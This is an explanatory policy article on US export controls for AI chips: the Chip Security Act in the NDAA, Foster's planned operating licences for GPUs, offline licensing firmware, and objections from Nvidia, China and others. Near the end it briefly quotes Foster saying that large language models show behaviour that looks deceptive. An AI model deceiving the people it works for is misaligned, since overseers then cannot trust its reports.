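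*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes reports in July 2026 that the Senate would add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to its version of the NDAA. The Chinese embassy in Washington objected to "inserting negative content about China" and warned of arbitrary damage to supply chains.

The other two bills go well beyond tracking. The AI Overwatch Act would stop American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of foreign chipmaking machines, including those of the Dutch company ASML, and give partner countries 150 days to align their controls.

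Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his approval on 3 December 2026, shortly before he opened the hearing with Jensen Huang. It was the first time he had signalled support for the bills, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), which quotes Politico. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include all three measures and needed only Scott's approval.

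As of 5 December 2026, the Chip Security Act was not law. Negotiators were still preparing the final text of the NDAA, which both chambers must pass and the president must sign. The wording matters because supporters describe the Act differently. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backs all three bills, wants every exported chip tagged so that officials can tell which country it goes to. Faisal describes a requirement for "location tracking or inventory monitoring", which suggests Commerce could choose between the two. If "inventory monitoring" includes companies' own inventory software, Commerce could choose a method that failed CSET's test.

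The White House has not said publicly whether it supports the three bills. Its silence does not necessarily mean consent, since in 2025 it backed Nvidia's lobbying to remove a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the defence bill. It would also keep much influence after signing, because the Commerce Department answers to the president. Under the committee's text, the department would choose the method of checking and decide whether to keep a register and whether exporters ever need anything stronger.

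## Foster's plan to license the running of advanced chips

Foster originally wanted to go further than the Chip Security Act. Besides tracking, the bill he described to Reuters on 5 May 2025 would have required a start-up lock, which stops a chip from booting without the right export licence. He was still asking manufacturers how to build one, so he probably had no finished design.

### What happened to the start-up lock

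Eight days later, the text Huizenga prepared for the U.S. House of Representatives did not require a lock. Foster's allies may never have agreed to one. Krishnamoorthi and John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House's select committee on China, both endorsed location checks in the Reuters article, but the article quotes neither of them on the lock.

The closest substitute was the study of ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, but later drafts dropped it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a cost estimate for the committee's version, does not list a lock among the likely mechanisms.

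The Center for AI Safety says the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a draft as prohibiting features that could disable a chip without due process. Huizenga's June 2026 revision in the U.S. House of Representatives is weaker than either description. It does not require such features, but it does not ban them either, and it leaves Commerce's other enforcement powers under export law intact.

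Foster returned to the idea in the MIT Technology Review interview of 12 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny, he said he would introduce a stricter bill in 2027 requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs, and that a chip would need a valid licence before it could connect. After the Megaspeed scandal, he expected "a lot of political pressure" on companies to check properly where their chips are.

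The start-up lock would have enforced the export licences that BIS already issues, which mainly concern who may receive a chip. An operating licence would instead be a separate permission to use the chip, and the owner might have to keep renewing it.

### How an operating licence could work

Bot Mutiny and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) describe Foster's plan as a licence to run advanced chips and a check before the chips are connected. Neither account says who would issue the licence, how long it would last, or what would happen to a chip that failed the check.

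James Petrie's 2024 paper *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* offers one way to fill in these details. It proposes "offline licensing", in which a chip disables itself unless it has an unused licence from a regulator. The chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, would check for the licence.

Suppose, for illustration, that BIS issued the licences. A data centre in Malaysia would apply by submitting the identity of each of its chips. After vetting the company, BIS would create a short digital file for each chip, stating how long that chip may run, and sign the file with a secret key. The data centre would load the file onto the chip. The chip's firmware would check that BIS had signed the file, that the file was meant for that chip, and that nobody had used it before. If so, the chip would work until its allowance ran out, after which the data centre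 would need a new file.

Under the licensing plan, the regulator signs a licence and the chip verifies it, whereas in the location check the chip signs a message and a server verifies it. A smuggler who extracts one chip's key can defeat the location check for that chip, but a thief who steals the regulator's signing key could write valid licences for every chip in the system.

An owner could get around a licence's expiry date by setting the chip's clock back, so the chip could instead count its hours of operation. A licence for 2,000 hours would last about 83 days if the chip ran continuously, and a chip that disappeared into China would stop working after at most 2,000 more hours of use. A lock that checks the licence only at start-up would not stop a chip that its owner never switches off.

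A chip without a valid licence could fail to boot, run slowly, or run with its connections switched off. Foster's word "connect" suggests the last of these, but it could refer to connecting to the internet or to other chips. Blocking internet access would do little to hinder a Chinese weapons laboratory, which might well keep its computers offline anyway. It would be much more effective to block connections between chips, because training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. In 2025 Foster said he feared the Chinese military using "large arrays of chips", and only blocking connections between chips would prevent that.

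Petrie thinks that existing chips could support offline licensing within a year if they have three fairly common security features, and that Nvidia's H100 appears to have them. The chip must be able to verify its firmware, block a return to an older version, and store data securely. The weakness is physical tampering. Someone with the right equipment could probably defeat the lock on one chip, though Petrie expects this to be expensive and hard to repeat reliably across thousands of chips.

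That makes a lock look easier than Reuters suggested in 2025, but it is only a design. The firmware would also have to be installed before a smuggler gets the chip, because nobody can force a smuggler to install it later. So the hundreds of thousands of chips that may have reached China in 2024 and 2025 would keep running.

### From reporting to permission

Somebody has to act on the results of a location check. If a server in Johor stops responding, BIS can ask the exporter what happened or send an inspector, but the server keeps working in the meantime. If the server has gone to China, BIS may learn that it is missing but has no practical way to get it back. BIS could still decline to renew an operating licence, however. The best argument for Foster's plan is that it would reduce the value of smuggled chips even if investigators never found them.

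Mistakes in a licence check would do more damage than mistakes in a location check. If a location check wrongly flagged one chip in a thousand in a fleet of 100,000, investigators would have 100 false leads. A licence check with the same error rate would stop 100 chips belonging to honest owners from working, and some of those failures could interrupt larger jobs running across many chips. A grace period would help honest owners, but it would also apply to smugglers.

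Foster's plan would also require far more administrative work than the Chip Security Act, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to require the equivalent of ten more full-time employees at BIS and to cost $12 million through 2031. With 2,000-hour licences, 100,000 chips in continuous use would need more than 400,000 renewals a year. Officials could not review each one, so they would have to approve operators and let software issue the licences. A dishonest company that passed the initial vetting would then receive renewals automatically until somebody noticed.

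An operating licence could also help restrict remote users whom location checks miss, without the chip having to identify them. BIS could require a licensed data centre to keep records of its customers and not rent to prohibited ones, and could refuse to renew the licence if the data centre broke these conditions. Auditors would still have to discover the violation, but BIS could then penalise the data centre quickly in countries where American courts and inspectors have little power.

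Licensing the running of chips would take Foster's proposals further into compute governance, which means steering the development or use of AI by regulating the chips and data centres it runs on. Chips are attractive to regulate because few companies make them and officials can count them, whereas anyone with a copy of an AI model can copy it again. The government already relies on this advantage when it uses export controls to restrict who may buy chips. A renewable licence would give it a continuing say over the buyer's conduct, and could in principle include conditions on the kind of AI the buyer develops. Foster does not propose such conditions in his reported remarks.

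#### Would it cover chips in the United States?

Foster's 2025 lock applied only to chips that needed an export licence, so it would not have affected an American company running its chips at home. The Chip Security Act has the same limit, and Huizenga's June revision states explicitly that it does not direct Commerce to apply any requirement to chips in the United States. The reported wording of the 2026 plan, licences "to operate advanced GPUs", contains no such limit. The plan could cover every advanced chip, or Foster could have been speaking loosely about exported ones.

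Smugglers can buy chips inside the United States, where export controls do not prohibit sales even to Chinese-owned firms such as Aivres. If chips for American customers had no lock, smugglers would look for those. Congress could close this gap by requiring the lock in all chips, and could limit the daily inconvenience by giving domestic owners automatic, long-lasting licences. But American companies would then need the government's permission to run computers they already owned, and export law, which governs transfers abroad, would be an odd basis for that requirement.

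### Objections to a remote lock

Nvidia has publicly opposed such measures. In August 2025 it called back doors and kill switches permanent flaws and a gift to hackers, Tom's Hardware reported. In October 2026 it played down the problem that a lock would solve, telling MIT Technology Review that the diversion of American chips was "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has. Huang admitted to the Senate in December that smuggling happens, which weakens that statement somewhat, though he gave no figure that would contradict it.

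Nvidia's slogan is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware", and supporters of the Chip Security Act have mostly responded by agreeing. The Center for AI Safety says it doesn't want them either, and defends location checks on the ground that a chip would keep working exactly as designed even after someone moved it. Foster can't use that defence for his new plan, which is meant to stop chips from working. In 2027 he will have to defend something that his allies have spent more than a year saying they would never ask for. Lilly, in *US Bill Aims To Crack Down On Smuggling NVIDIA's AI Chips*, called even the 2025 version "a kill switch of sorts" and compared it to a wheel clamp.

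Foster could still reject the term "back door". The Center for AI Safety defines one as hidden, undocumented access to a system, and a licence check could be public and documented. It also would not have to read the owner's data, unlike the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read private communications. The government abandoned that chip after a fierce backlash. But Nvidia's narrower objection would still hold, because the company accepts software features "controlled by the user", and a licence check would be useless if the user could turn it off.

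#### Attackers

How dangerous a lock would be depends on its design. If a central server could send a command to switch a chip off, an attacker who took over that server could shut down data centres around the world. Offline licensing needs no such command. The attacker could still forge licences for smuggled chips or stop the regulator from issuing renewals, but chips with time left on their licences would keep running. If every owner renewed at least ten days before expiry, a nine-day outage would not stop any chips.

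Longer licences make the system safer against this kind of attack and less effective against smuggling. A one-year licence would protect a hospital's AI service from almost any disruption at the regulator, but it could also give a smuggler nearly a year of use. A firmware flaw would be more serious, because it might let an attacker disable chips directly, however long their licences lasted. Nvidia's warning therefore applies most strongly to a remote off switch and less strongly to a licence that expires.

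Trade associations have also complained that many data centres are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to outside networks. These centres could not complete an online licence check, but staff could carry in an offline licence by hand.

#### China and other foreign buyers

China objected to location tracking before the United States had required it. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives in late July 2025 over American efforts on location tracking and alleged security risks in the H20, an AI chip that Washington had recently cleared for sale to China. Nvidia strongly denied that the H20 contained tracking functions, according to Tom's Hardware. If its chips needed an operating licence to run, Nvidia could not deny that the US government was able to stop them.

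The plan's effect on approved sales is a harder problem than Beijing's anger about smuggled chips, which would be a poor reason to drop the plan. A Chinese company that legally bought H200 chips would depend on Washington to keep them running, so it might choose a slower domestic chip instead. Buyers elsewhere could reason the same way. Transformer describes the fear that surveillance features could drive foreign customers away from American technology, and a lock gives them more reason to leave than a tracker does. Tom's Hardware adds that other governments might respond with their own requirements.

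The reply is that many of these customers cannot freely buy unlocked chips. Since November 2026 an exporter has needed a licence to send advanced chips to Malaysia or Brazil, and BIS might approve more sales if it could later correct a mistaken approval. Petrie similarly argues that the mechanism could allow sales to customers whom export rules would otherwise exclude. A cloud company in Kuala Lumpur would probably rather have a chip with conditions than none, though a German company that can already buy freely would gain nothing.

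#### The power of the issuer

Whoever issued the licences could put a company out of business by not renewing them. An administration might delay renewals for a firm that had criticised it, or threaten to withhold them from an allied country's data centres during a trade dispute. If Nvidia issued the licences, it would have the same power over its own customers, including some that design competing chips.

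Congress could reduce this danger by writing the grounds for refusal into the law, requiring written reasons, and keeping licences valid during an appeal. The appeal would have to be quick, because a smuggler could use it to gain time. Chips could also require signatures from any two of three independent bodies, so that no single body could unlock a smuggled chip or shut down a lawful one. These measures would not reassure a foreign government if all three bodies were American.

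### Foster's other statements on AI

Foster worked on AI in Congress well before the chip bills. He chaired the AI task force that the House Financial Services Committee set up in 2019, and served on the bipartisan House task force that published its report on AI policy in December 2024.

In the May 2025 Reuters interview, Foster said that the Chinese military might use smuggled chips to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a theoretical form of AI that could rival human abilities. He called AGI "as immediate as nuclear technology". Reynolds reports that ten days later, on S&P Global's MediaTalk podcast, Foster discussed deepfakes and the need for secure digital identities, including digital driver's licences. Like his chip proposals, digital identities would use technology to verify that something is what it appears to be.

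He has also expressed concern about AI systems themselves, whoever owns them. He told the news site FedScoop that some of the potential problems with AGI were already visible in large language models, in "behavior that looks like deceptive behavior", according to Potomac Officers Club's *Physicist Lawmaker*. In a television interview, Fox 32 Chicago's *Congressman warns AI could pose serious risks to humanity*, he discussed security threats, job losses and the need for stronger safeguards.

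If Foster is concerned only about China, he can leave American data centres out of the licensing scheme, except as needed to stop chips sold domestically from being smuggled abroad. If he also wants the scheme to guard against dangerous AI wherever companies develop it, it would have to cover American data centres and set conditions on what they do. His reported remarks about the 2027 bill are about smuggling and the location of chips.
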